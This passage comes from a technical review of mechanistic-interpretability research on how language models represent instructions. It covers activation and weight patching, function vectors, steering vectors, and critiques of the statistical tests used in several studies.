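| 0.99 | 49.0 | −4,901 | Animal's colour, 1B base, layers 6 and 15 |

With 100 queries, no share gives a value closer to zero than −985, and no printed value is closer. Where all 100 outcomes agree, the standard error is zero and the tables print minus infinity.

The p-values are therefore not evidence of superadditivity. If the inequality held on half the queries, the p-value would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁹. A share of 0.01 gives an even smaller p-value, about 3 × 10⁻²⁶⁹, so a pair for which the inequality failed on 99 of 100 queries looks like one of the strongest results. The pairs listed for that task are the best by logit rather than by rank, so the test probably used logits. Layer 3 alone raised the answer's logit by 8.16, and adding layer 4 brought the increase only to 8.69.

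Readers can still recover the shares by solving the formula for s. Near one half, two different shares can round to the same t-value, but the p-value usually shows which is correct. For layers 3 and 7 on the flying task in the 1B SFT model, shares of 0.39 and 0.62 both give a t-value of −1,012. The printed p-value of 1.483 × 10⁻²⁰⁰ matches 0.39, since 0.62 would give 1.452 × 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bigoulaeva and colleagues use this pair as an example of superadditivity, but the inequality held for only 39 of the 100 queries. A test against 0.5 would have shown that this is significantly less than half.

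The shares are hard to interpret by themselves because they don't measure how large the effects are. In the 1B base model, layers 4 and 8 have a clear joint effect on average in the flying task, but the inequality held for only 57 queries, so the average gain must come largely from a minority of queries with big improvements. In the DPO model, the inequality held for 67 queries with layers 0 and 3 on antonyms, even though the joint patch did worse on average than either layer alone.

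Ties probably explain much of this second result. If neither the single patches nor the joint patch changes an answer's rank, the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, which counts as a success. The single-layer test results suggest that answers often fail to improve. These tests seem to compare each layer's effect with twice itself, which is a success only when the effect is zero or negative. If so, copying layer 3 in the 1B SFT model failed to improve the answer's rank for 60 of the 100 antonyms, and the other 40 must have gained at least 0.35 on average to produce the overall average gain of 0.14.

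These values come from the second version of the preprint. The abstract of Bigoulaeva and colleagues' ACL 2026 version still describes a "non-linear causal interaction", but anyone relying on the test should check that version and the released code for a correction. A better test would calculate f(xᵢ ∪ xⱼ) − f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ) for each query and check whether the average is above zero. This would measure the size of the interaction and count ties as zero rather than as evidence for it.

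### Other explanations for a joint effect

Correcting the test would not show why a pair of layers does better than the sum of the two layers' separate effects. Each layer may hold a part of the instruction that is useful only with the other part, but several simpler explanations are possible. The ones below follow from the design of the experiment, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues don't test them.

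Measuring effects by reciprocal rank can make patches look nonadditive even when their effects on the logit are additive. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 2, and nine other tokens have logits between 4.5 and 5.5. The answer is in tenth place, with a reciprocal rank of 0.1. Two patches each raise its logit by 2, and together they raise it by 4. Either patch alone brings the logit to 4, which leaves the answer in tenth place, for a gain of 0. Both together bring it to 6, which puts the answer in first place, for a gain of 0.9, so the effects look superadditive. If the nine competitors instead had logits between 2.5 and 3.5, each patch alone would gain 0.9, and so would the pair, so the same effects would look strongly subadditive.

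A subtler problem is that the later patch overwrites the earlier one. Suppose a researcher copies the source run's state after layer 3 into the filler token. The filler comes before the query and has no instruction words to attend to, so layers 4 to 7 update the copied state without the information available in the source run. By layer 7, the state may no longer be useful. Copying in the source run's state after layer 7 replaces it, which could help even if both layers carried the same information.

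To see how this can look like superadditivity, let

- A be the benefit when layers 4 to 7 read the copied layer 3 state,
- D be the benefit when later layers read what remains of it, and
- B be the benefit when those later layers read the copied layer 7 state instead.

If these benefits simply add, then

effect of layer 3 alone = A + D

effect of layer 7 alone = B

effect of both = A + B

The joint effect minus the sum of the single effects is −D. If the drifted state is harmful, D is negative and the pair is superadditive, even though no part of the model depends on both states at once. For example, if A = 0.03, D = −0.02 and B = 0.02, the single effects are 0.01 and 0.02, and the joint effect is 0.05. If the drifted state is still useful, D is positive and the pair is subadditive, again only because of the drift.

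The residual stream is a running total, so layers 3 and 7 can't hold the instruction in two independent parts the way two attention heads might.

Some pairs of layers satisfy the inequality without any useful interaction. Patching the last layer at the filler token should have no effect, so a pair that includes it should have the same effect as the other layer alone, which satisfies the inequality as an equality. This probably explains the share of 0.99 for layers 6 and 15 on the colour task, where layer 6 alone and the pair both gave 0.11. The inequality can also hold when both patches are harmful. In the 1B base model, patching layer 3 lowered the antonym's logit by 5.42, patching layer 5 lowered it by 6.17, and patching both lowered it by 6.29. Because −6.29 is greater than −11.59, the sum of the separate effects, this pair counts as superadditive even though it did worse than either layer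 alone.

Choosing the best patches may exaggerate the joint effects as well as the scores, because a 1B model has 120 pairs of layers but only 16 single layers. If 17 of 100 answers rose from far down the ranking to first place and the others didn't move, the average gain would be 0.17 with a standard error of about 0.04. With this much sampling error, the best of 120 scores is likely to be an overestimate, while the single-layer scores in the comparison are less biased. The excess for layers 4 and 8 on the flying task is at least 0.05, so at least some of it may be real.

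Finally, the interaction may have little to do with instructions in particular. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the interaction between a patched part and the signals that bypass it:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the part) × (change in the bypassing signals) × (maximum curvature)

The changes are the distances between the states in the two original runs. The curvature measures how nonlinear the path from these states to the output score is, and if it is zero, there is no interaction. The choice of score affects the curvature because the score is the last step in that path.

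The similarity of the two prompts also matters. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by the effect of restoring each one and by the effect of removing it. Without interactions, the two rankings would be the same. On the Mary and John task, their correlation was 0.92 when the second prompt only swapped the names, but 0.51 when it differed more. In Bigoulaeva and colleagues' study, one run contains a full instruction and the other only a filler token. With prompts this different, large interactions would be unsurprising, whatever the copied states contain.

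### How to separate the explanations

A single experiment with four runs per query could test most of these alternatives. For layers 3 and 7, the four runs would set the filler token's state at each layer to either its original state or the state from the instruction, covering every combination.

| Run | State after layer 3 | State after layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | filler | filler |
| Layer 3 only | instruction | filler |
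| Layer 7 only | filler | instruction |
| Both | instruction | instruction |

The "layer 3 only" run is the new one. Bigoulaeva and colleagues let the copied state drift after layer 3, but here the researcher would put the filler's original state back after layer 7. Only layers 4 to 7 could then read the copied state. If Y is the score in each run, the interaction is

Y(both) − Y(layer 3 only) − Y(layer 7 only) + Y(neither)

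With the additive benefits above, this comes to (A + B) − A − B + 0 = 0. An interaction that appeared in the original experiment but not in this one would suggest drift. Kadu and colleagues' test of the two GPT-2 heads has the same form, since they also hold the downstream part fixed while changing the upstream one.

The score should be the logit difference between two plausible answers, such as "yes" and "no", reported alongside reciprocal rank. An interaction that appears in reciprocal rank but not in the logit difference could come from the shape of the reciprocal rank scale, or from a rise in the logits of both answers. Choosing the layer pairs on half of the queries and measuring them on the other half would remove the selection effect. Leaving out the last layer would remove the bare equalities.

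If an interaction remained after all these checks, it would still be unclear whether both layers carry the specific task. A researcher could test this with the colour and flying tasks, which use the same animals as queries, by copying the layer 3 state from the colour instruction and the layer 7 state from the flying instruction into the same run. If this mixed pair answered the flying question as well as a matched pair did, layer 3 would be contributing something general, such as a readiness to answer. If it did much worse, the layer 3 state would have to contain information about the particular task, and the two layers would be carrying the instruction jointly.

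## Do instructions and worked examples use the same attention heads?

A user can ask for Egypt's capital with a written instruction or with worked examples, such as "Q: Japan A: Tokyo Q: Chile A: Santiago". If the model converted both prompts into the same internal signal, researchers could detect or change the task without knowing how the user had expressed it. Davidson and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) compared the most important attention heads for each kind of prompt and found that most of them differ. They conclude in their abstract that the two kinds "elicit different, partly overlapping mechanisms". The difference in heads seems real, but it is less clear that the model represents the task in two different ways.

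### Task vectors

The method grew out of research on worked examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with "Yellow". To separate the task from the query, they replaced "Corn" with a dummy query, such as "Plum", and saved the state at the final arrow after a middle layer. They then copied this state, which they called a task vector, into the arrow of a prompt that contained only "Corn →". Across 18 tasks and seven models, the models kept about 80–90% of their accuracy with examples when patched this way, compared with 10–20% when they had neither examples nor a patch.

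The task vector could override examples of a different task. When the prompt's examples were about picking the last item in a list and the copied vector came from prompts about picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. Less is known about how models build these vectors. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt.

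### From whole states to attention heads

A task vector is a whole residual-stream state, so it contains much besides the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the particular attention heads that bring the task to the last token. Their recipe has five steps:

1. For a task t, run the model on many prompts with correct examples, and average each head's output at the final token. Call this average ā.
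2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that they no longer show a consistent task. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with ā, and measure the indirect effect, which here is the rise in the probability of the correct answer.

3. Average this effect over prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the highest averages.
4. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for task t. This sum is the function vector v.
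5. Add v to the residual stream at the final token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

The vector is averaged over many queries, so it can't simply carry one finished answer, but it can still carry the type of answer. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode the words a task can produce, though this information alone was not enough to reconstruct a working vector.

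In GPT-J, the function vector comes from 10 of the model's 448 attention heads. Across six tasks, adding this vector to the hidden state at one layer raised accuracy on prompts with no examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only queries that the model could answer with ten examples. Adding the average of the whole hidden state at that layer instead raised accuracy only to 9.5%. The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. With prompts like 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the share of completions that contained the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

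These experiments show that the heads are sufficient to induce a task, but not that the model depends on them. Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scored heads in the same way over 37 tasks. According to *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), they found that function-vector heads affect accuracy on worked examples more than induction heads do, especially in larger models. (Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.)

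### Replacing the examples with instructions

Davidson and colleagues applied the method to written instructions. Their instruction function vector is a sum of attention head outputs at the final token, whereas Bigoulaeva and colleagues' instruction vectors are whole hidden states at the end of the instruction.

Davidson and colleagues used 50 simple tasks, including translation, finding antonyms and picking the fruit from a list. They tested 12 models, made up of four OLMo 2 7B checkpoints and eight base and tuned Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave examples of each task to a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, and used it to generate roughly 200 short and 200 longer instructions per task. For each model and task, they kept the five instructions that gave the highest accuracy and averaged each attention head's output over 100 prompts.

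Instructions have no answers to shuffle, so step 2 needed a new uninformative prompt. Davidson and colleagues used the three kinds of uninformative text described earlier, roughly matching each to the real instruction's length and its probability under the model. For the instruction "Create an opposing term", these included:

| Replacement | Example | What the real instruction adds |
|---|---|---|
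| Tokens sampled from the model | "cabbage(path_info ===" | Ordinary language, the presence of a task and the specific task |
| Wikipedia text | "In normal gas exchange" | The presence of a task and the specific task |
| Instruction for another task | "Change to past state" | The specific task |

Davidson and colleagues averaged the effects over all three kinds, so their ranking can include heads that signal that a task is present as well as heads that represent the particular task. They report that the top heads were similar for each kind, so this mixture may not matter much.

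### How well the vectors work

Adding an instruction function vector to a prompt that contained only a query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The tuned 8B Llama model answered 7.7% of queries correctly without an instruction and 85.1% with one, so a vector that raised its accuracy to 50% would recover about 55% of the gain from the instruction.

When Davidson and colleagues added the vectors to prompts with ten shuffled examples, the vectors from worked examples did better than instruction function vectors, which did poorly. This is partly a result of the design, because step 2 selects example heads for their ability to correct the model's answers on prompts with shuffled examples.

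Adding both vectors to the same layer usually worked better than adding either one, and Davidson and colleagues infer that the vectors carry complementary information. Their control weakens this inference, because adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding the two different ones for some models and tests. Part of the benefit therefore comes from a stronger intervention. The control also doesn't match strengths exactly, since doubling a vector doubles its length, while adding two equally long vectors at right angles gives a sum only 1.41 times as long. Testing each vector and their sum at a range of lengths would separate the effect of strength from the effect of new information.

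### How many heads do they share?

Davidson and colleagues compared the top 20 heads for instructions with the top 20 for worked examples. The two sets shared seven heads in the 3B Llama models and four in the 8B models, in both the base and tuned versions.

This overlap is small, but much larger than chance. Two random sets of 20 heads would share about 0.6 heads on average in the 3B models, which have 672 heads, and 0.4 in the 8B models, which have 1,024. Even if both sets came from the same third of the 8B models' layers, the expected overlap would be only about 1.2. So the heads that matter for instructions are far more likely than other heads to matter for examples.

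Noise in selecting the heads could also lower the overlap. Davidson and colleagues used one random seed, but when they varied the length of the instructions and the kind of replacement text, the top instruction heads changed little. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) used a different method to choose the top ten heads for worked examples, and 7 to 10 of them stayed the same when the prompts changed. If Davidson and colleagues' method is about as stable, noise explains only a small part of the difference.

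The effects of instruction heads are also smaller and more spread out. In the four Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, restoring one of the top 20 example heads raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 points for the top instruction heads. The median head in the whole model had an effect two to six times as large for instructions as for examples, but even that was only about a thousandth of a percentage point or less. A fixed limit of 20 heads therefore captures less of what the model does with an instruction than with examples.

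### Is the relationship one-sided?

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, for example by running prompts with worked examples and adding up the outputs of the instruction heads. These always did worse than vectors whose heads matched the prompt type, but instruction heads usually did better with examples than example heads did with instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that instruction heads play a minor role in learning from examples, while example heads are less useful for instructions.

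The effects of individual heads support this conclusion in absolute but not relative terms. The percentages below compare each set of heads with the set selected for that kind of prompt.

| Llama model | Instruction heads on examples | Relative to example heads | Example heads on instructions | Relative to instruction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.29 points | 21% | 0.18 points | 50% |
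| 3B tuned | 0.41 points | 16% | 0.27 points | 37% |
| 8B base | 0.31 points | 23% | 0.10 points | 33% |
| 8B tuned | 0.37 points | 25% | 0.19 points | 28% |

In all four models, example heads come closer to matching instruction heads on instructions than instruction heads come to matching example heads on examples, because the best example heads have very large effects on their own task. The mixed-vector experiments are still some evidence of an asymmetry, since they measure accuracy directly, but the direction of the asymmetry depends on whether one compares absolute or relative effects.

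### What post-training changes

Function vectors extracted from instructions in OLMo 2 7B worked better after SFT than in the base model, and better still after DPO. The final reinforcement-learning stage made little difference. Vectors extracted from worked examples were already effective in the base model.

The base OLMo model already answered 82.4% of queries correctly with its five best instructions per task, compared with 83.6% for the final model, but its instruction function vector was weaker. Post-training may therefore have changed how the instruction reaches the final token rather than teaching the model to follow instructions, at least for these simple tasks. In the Llama models, the heads selected only for instructions were several layers deeper than the example heads before tuning, but at almost the same depth afterwards.

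Davidson and colleagues also added tuned models' instruction function vectors to the corresponding base models. In three base models, this raised accuracy almost to the level the vectors produced in the tuned models. The layers after the intervention could evidently use these vectors, even though the base models' own vectors were less effective. In the Llama 3.2 base models, the vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. A transferred vector may carry a general readiness to answer as well as information about the task. Comparing it with another task's vector from the same tuned model would show how much of the improvement is specific to the task.

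### Do different heads mean different representations?

The fixed intervention layer can't explain the low overlap, because Davidson and colleagues selected the heads before adding any vector. The fixed layer does affect accuracy. In the base 8B Llama model, they added both vectors after layer 11, but the best layers were 8 for the example vector and 15 for the instruction vector. Choosing the best layer for each model raised accuracy without changing the overall pattern.

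The limit of 20 heads matters more, because the top 20 could differ considerably even if the same 50 or 100 heads contributed to both kinds of prompt but ranked in a different order. Averaging over tasks also hides specialized heads. A head that raised the probability of the correct answer by 10 points on one task and did nothing on the other 49 would average 0.2 points, less than the typical top instruction head. Li and colleagues avoided this problem when studying worked examples by selecting heads separately for each task.

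The two searches also start from different uninformative prompts. The example search uses shuffled examples, and shuffled examples of capitals still contain the names of capitals, so the model can infer that the answer should be one. It can't infer this from the Wikipedia text used in the instruction search. A head that supplies the type of answer could therefore have a large effect in the instruction experiment and almost none in the example experiment, even if it did the same thing in both. Patching head activations from both kinds of prompt into the same bare query would remove the difference in starting prompts.

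Even completely separate sets of heads could represent a task the same way, by writing the same direction into the residual stream. Todd and colleagues found that their heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples. An instruction has no such answers, so other heads may have to extract the task from its words. Davidson and colleagues compared the directions only within the shared heads. There, examples and instructions produced less similar outputs than short and long instructions did, although the similarity increased in later layers. Comparing the summed outputs of each full set of heads on the same task would be a more direct test.

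The same heads can also write different directions. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extracted function vectors for seven concepts, such as antonyms, from worked examples in several formats. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions, even though patching between formats selected the same heads as patching within one format. Some of the difference between instructions and examples could therefore come from prompt format.

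### Evidence for a shared representation

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method could have missed a common representation. Opiełka and colleagues found something similar across formats, though they did not compare examples with instructions. They looked for heads whose outputs were similar when two prompts involved the same concept, even if the formats differed. In Llama 3.1 8B, only one of the top 20 such heads was also among the top 20 selected by patching. The overlap was 12 for the top 50 and 28 for the top 100, so the choice of cut-off can matter a lot.

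They then summed these heads' outputs into what they call concept vectors and tested them in Llama 3.1 70B. One prompt mixed examples of antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". The antonym function vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points, apparently because it encoded the multiple-choice format. The concept vector from the same questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points. However, concept vectors could not induce a task that was absent from the prompt, which helps explain why patching missed them.

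Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared instructions and examples directly. They converted each head's output into the words it promoted most and looked for heads whose words described the task. One head in the tuned 8B Llama model promoted words for "cities" whether the prompt asked for a capital or gave examples of capitals. When the task was to name a product's maker, it promoted "companies". Across 17 tasks, instructions and examples shared 73% of these lexical task heads on average. Most of the lexical task heads were not among the top 20 function-vector heads.

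The 73% is not directly comparable with Davidson and colleagues' four to seven heads out of 20. A head qualified if a word from a prepared list appeared among its top ten words in at least 10% of prompts. The search used the same list for both kinds of prompt, which favours heads that behave alike in both. A word such as "cities" may also describe the type of answer rather than the whole task, since it would equally suit a request for a country's largest city.

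The patching results don't depend on that count. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts with instructions or examples, scaled them up and copied them into runs on bare queries. Outputs from both kinds of prompt improved accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, did not have the same effect. This is good evidence that the heads carry some of the same task information for both kinds of prompt. Patching recovered only about 10% of performance on some tasks and up to 90% on others, so much of the mechanism may still differ.

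Other methods also suggest that models process instructions and examples differently. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, found that prompting methods with similar accuracy can change a model's representations in different ways. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, froze the model's weights and learned a scaling factor between 0 and 1 for each attention head's output. They could suppress either instruction following or learning from examples without disrupting the other. This is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than a low overlap between two lists of heads, because it shows that one ability can continue without heads that the other needs.

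However, the same method often found different sets of heads for a single task. Across experiments on syntax, common sense and mathematics, 84% of heads helped or hurt performance in at least one of ten runs, but only a small share did so in every run. A model with so many alternative sets of heads could have separable sets for instructions and examples even if it normally uses many of the same heads for both. To find out which heads it normally uses, researchers could switch off the lexical task heads, the instruction heads and the example heads in turn, and test both kinds of prompt each time. If both kinds depend on a shared representation in the lexical task heads, switching those heads off should impair performance on both, while switching off only the instruction heads or only the example heads should mainly impair performance on the corresponding kind.

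## Which weights did instruction tuning change to produce this behaviour?

Fine-tuning usually changes almost every weight in a model slightly, so the useful question is which changes make the model follow instructions better. Activation patching can't answer this by itself, because patching a head's output may transfer the task even if the head only passes on what earlier neurons wrote. For example, tuning might raise an early neuron's signal from 0 to 1 on prompts that ask for capital letters, without changing the middle-layer head that copies the signal to the last token.

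Sun and colleagues therefore copy weights instead of activations. They find that the most important changes are in early MLP neurons, while activation patching mostly identifies attention heads in the middle layers. The evidence for early neurons is fairly good for a few formatting instructions, but the evidence that the middle-layer heads only pass the signal on is weaker.

### Steering with difference vectors

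The method needs a way to tell whether a model has registered an instruction. Sun and colleagues take theirs from research on steering, which means adding a vector to a model's states to change its output. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, studied instructions that constrain a response, such as using no commas or answering in JSON. They ran N prompts with and without the constraint and averaged the difference in the residual stream at the last token of the prompt:

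v(ℓ) = (1/N) Σₙ [h(ℓ) with the instruction − h(ℓ) without it]

Averaging over requests on different topics removes most of what is specific to one request. They then scaled v to length 1, which gives a direction u, and replaced the state h at one layer with

h + (m − h·u) u

Here m is the average projection onto u when the prompt contains the instruction. The formula sets the state's component along u to m and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. They applied it at every token position.

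When the prompt didn't mention the constraint, four instruction-tuned models satisfied it by accident about 10% of the time, for instance by writing a sentence without commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt did state the constraint, accuracy was already between 60% and 90%. Steering then noticeably helped two of the four models, and the gain was statistically significant only for Phi-3. The vector therefore carries some, but far from all, of what the instruction conveys. It is least useful when the instruction contains a detail that varies, such as the exact sentence that must end the response, because averaging removes that detail.

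Vectors from the tuned Gemma 2 models also steered the corresponding base models. In the 2-billion-parameter base model, they worked better than the model's own vectors. This suggests, as did Davidson and colleagues' results with instruction function vectors, that tuning mainly improves how earlier layers produce the signal.

### Why the best steering layer is not a storage site

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. Steering may therefore work over a range of layers. Successful steering at layer 18 doesn't show that layer 18 stores the instruction, because the vector could come from any earlier layer.

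Stolfo and colleagues chose the layer by trying several on separate prompts and keeping the most accurate one that didn't produce degenerate text. For the instruction to write in lowercase, they chose these layers:

| Model | Prompt without the instruction | Prompt with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 18 | 30 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 17 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | none helped |

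A model's weights are the same in both columns, so a storage site could not move from layer 18 to layer 6. The best layer depends on what the prompt already supplies. Similarly, the best layer for editing a fact was largely unrelated to where causal tracing located the fact.

A vector's direction can also be misleading. Stolfo and colleagues computed vectors for instructions to avoid a word, but adding them often made the word more likely. Subtracting the vector for including the word worked better. A vector can therefore produce the instructed behaviour without being the state that the instruction produces.

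### Transplanting one component

Sun and colleagues use the difference vector only as a yardstick. Their main experiments compare base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. Compute v at each layer of the tuned model. Steer the base model with each version and keep the layer that recovers the largest share of the accuracy gap between the two models. They call this the anchor layer, and in the 3B model it is layer 17 of 28.
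2. Give both models the same prompt x and measure how similar each one's state at the anchor layer is to v. Call this similarity F.
3. Copy the weights of one head or neuron, c, from the tuned model into the base model, and measure F again.
4. Calculate how much of the gap between the two models this closes, averaged over prompts:

E(c) = average of [F(base with c's tuned weights, x) − F(base, x)] / [F(tuned, x) − F(base, x)]

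If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the transplant, the component recovers 25% of the gap between the two models. The score is based on an internal state rather than the next token because a constraint such as "no commas" applies to the whole response.

A neuron in these models has three sets of weights. The gate and up weights determine when it is active and how strongly, and the down weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. Weight patching copies all three. For a head, it copies only the query and output weights, because in the two newer models several heads share the same key and value weights.

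The 3B model has about 229,000 neurons, so testing each one is slow. Sun and colleagues use a gradient to estimate the result instead. If θ is a weight, the estimated change in F is

Σ (θ_tuned − θ_base) × ∂F/∂θ

summed over the component's weights, with the gradient taken in the base model. Dividing by the same gap as before gives the estimated recovery. The estimate would be exact if F changed linearly with the weights. Sun and colleagues compared its highest-ranked components with those from exact patching:

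| Model | Shared among top 20 heads | Shared among top 1,000 neurons | Exact time for neurons | Estimated time for neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.0% | 80.1% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 53.3% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama 2 13B | 66.0% | 49.0% | 20.4 days | 28 seconds |

Two random lists of 1,000 neurons would share less than 1% of their neurons, so the estimate is informative. But in the larger models it misses about half of the neurons that exact patching ranks highest. Sun and colleagues rely on the estimate for almost all of their neuron rankings. They ran exact patching on neurons only in a few cases, to compare the two methods.

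### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

For comparison, Sun and colleagues also ran activation patching, copying one component's activation from the tuned model into the base model on the same prompt and scoring the result with F. Their main example is the IFEval task English Capital, which requires a response in English, entirely in capital letters. On this task, activation patching tended to give higher scores to heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons, while weight patching tended to give higher scores to neurons in the early layers. The top-scoring components from the two methods had little overlap.

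Within the neurons, the gate and up weights mattered most. Ranking neurons by the gate or up weights alone found many of the same neurons as ranking by all three sets of weights, while ranking by the down weights alone found far fewer. Tuning seems to have had more effect on when these neurons become active than on what they write, which would also explain why a base model's later layers can use a tuned model's vectors.

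Sun and colleagues then tested groups of top-ranked components on English Capital by disabling them and by restoring their tuned-model values in the base model.

| Components | Effect of disabling | Effect of restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Heads before the anchor, ranked by activation patching | Sharp drop in accuracy | Limited recovery |
| Neurons before the anchor, ranked by weight patching | Larger drop | Much larger recovery |
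| Heads after the anchor | Some are important | Weak recovery |
| Neurons after the anchor | Rapid loss of the behaviour | Large recovery |

From these results, they propose that early neurons produce the signal that represents the instruction, middle-layer attention heads gather it and pass it on, and later neurons carry out the instruction by turning the signal into output. The important heads also attended more to the instruction's tokens in the tuned model than in the base model.

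The early neurons seem to work together. Disabling a fairly small group of them made the behaviour collapse suddenly, although no single neuron accounted for it. The effects of later neurons were closer to additive. Pass-or-fail scoring may exaggerate the collapse, since one lowercase word is enough to fail the task, but it probably doesn't explain all of it, because the later neurons didn't show the same pattern. If early neurons do depend on one another, transplanting them one at a time will underestimate their importance, just as patching one layer at a time can miss a joint effect.

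### Have the heads really learned nothing?

A head can score low under weight patching even if tuning changed it. In the example from the start of this section, the head could multiply the neuron's signal by some gain. Tuning might change only the neuron, or it might also double the head's gain.

| | Only the neuron changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|
| Signal at the anchor in the base model | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
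| Signal at the anchor in the tuned model | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Recovery from copying the head's output | 100% | 100% |
| Recovery from copying the head's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Recovery from copying the neuron's weights | 100% | 50% |

The head gets the same two scores in both scenarios, even though it learned something in the second. Its new weights have no effect in the base model because the early neuron isn't supplying a signal there. Weight patching therefore favours components that can act without other changes upstream, which tend to be early ones. Putting the head's base weights into the tuned model would distinguish the scenarios, because this reverse transplant would leave the signal at 1 in the first and halve it in the second. Sun and colleagues don't use the reverse transplant to rank components.

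The attention result has the same ambiguity. A head may attend more to the instruction because its own weights changed or because earlier neurons changed its input. Leaving out the key and value weights adds to the ambiguity, since the value weights help determine what information a head copies.

The neurons also have a size advantage in the restoration tests. In some of these tests, Sun and colleagues restored equal percentages of heads and neurons, from 1% to 5%. In the 3B model, 5% of the neurons have about four times as many transplanted weights as 5% of the heads, so one would expect them to recover more.

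Sun and colleagues also used gradients to link the two kinds of component. For each of the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest, they found the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes best supported that head. On average, weight patching also found 34% to 37% of these neurons, depending on the model. This overlap is far above chance, but some of it comes from the method, because both rankings multiply the same weight changes by gradients derived from the same score F.

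### How the yardstick shapes the result

A component after the anchor layer cannot affect F, so the search for a source can only find components before it. For later components, Sun and colleagues instead measure how close the next-token probabilities are to the tuned model's. The order from source to execution therefore comes partly from the method, but the method does not account for the finding that the highest-ranked neurons come early within the layers before the anchor.

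The measure also determined which instructions they could study. They kept six of IFEval's 25 types of instruction because the others gave vectors too weak to use. These six concern commas, titles, sections, quotation marks, highlighting and capital letters. An instruction that the model represents in several directions, or differently for each request, would probably have been excluded. The account may not extend to such instructions, or to tasks like naming an antonym, which change the content of the answer rather than its form.

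Even for formatting instructions, the usefulness of a vector depends on the model. Stolfo and colleagues tried to steer four models towards including a title, with and without the instruction in the prompt, and in seven of the eight cases they found no layer that helped. Sun and colleagues obtained usable vectors for the same instruction from their Llama models.

Most of the detailed tests use English Capital alone. The broad division between heads and neurons also appeared in the other five tasks, but the top-ranked components differed (the next section discusses how much tasks share).

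Sun and colleagues also tested their component scores outside this framework by using them to merge models that other researchers had fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B for different purposes. When merging a coding model with an instruction-following one, they gave each model more influence over the heads and neurons where it scored higher. The merged model averaged 37.8 over six benchmarks, compared with 34.5 for the best alternative method. All of this lead came from IFEval, where the merged model scored 54.0, and its average on the other five benchmarks was slightly lower than the alternative's.

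The instruction-following model scored only 35.5 on IFEval, and a plain average of the two models scored 40.3. Preserving the right instruction-following weights probably would not be enough to beat the model they came from by 18 points. The scores are evidently useful for merging, but it is unclear how far this confirms that they identify where the ability is stored.

### Where training on a single subject acts

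In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) studied a related question for fine-tuning on one subject. Asiaee trained all the weights of Pythia-410M, a base model, on 1,024 examples of maths problems (GSM8K), general multiple-choice questions (MMLU) or biomedical questions (PubMedQA). Like Sun and colleagues, Asiaee copied activations from the trained model into the base model on the same prompt. The candidates were 384 attention heads and 24 whole MLP blocks. The score was the mean log-probability per token of the reference answer and the end-of-sequence token after it.

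| | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gain recovered by the top 5 components | 34% | 93% | 103% |
| Share recovered by the top 16 | 69% | 98% | 102% |
| Share of the gain due to the end-of-sequence token | 6% | 89% | 60–63% |
| Accuracy before training | 2.0% | 22.7% | 40.4% |
| Accuracy after training | 3.5% | 23.9% | 54.1% |

(A patched model can score slightly better than the trained one, which is why some shares exceed 100%.)

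The gain is concentrated in the fewest components on tasks where the model learned least about the subject. On MMLU, accuracy stayed around chance (25%), and most of the gain came from learning to stop after giving a letter. On PubMedQA, the trained model answered "yes" 99.7% of the time and was about as accurate as a model that always did. On maths, where solutions averaged 98 tokens, the gain was spread over more components. Instruction tuning also teaches format and when to stop, so a few components could account for much of its measured effect without representing any particular instruction.

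At least three of the top five components for every subject were MLP blocks, which seems to agree with Sun and colleagues. However, an MLP block in this model has about 32 times as many weights as an attention head, and copying activations can't distinguish a component that instruction tuning changed from one that passes on a signal.

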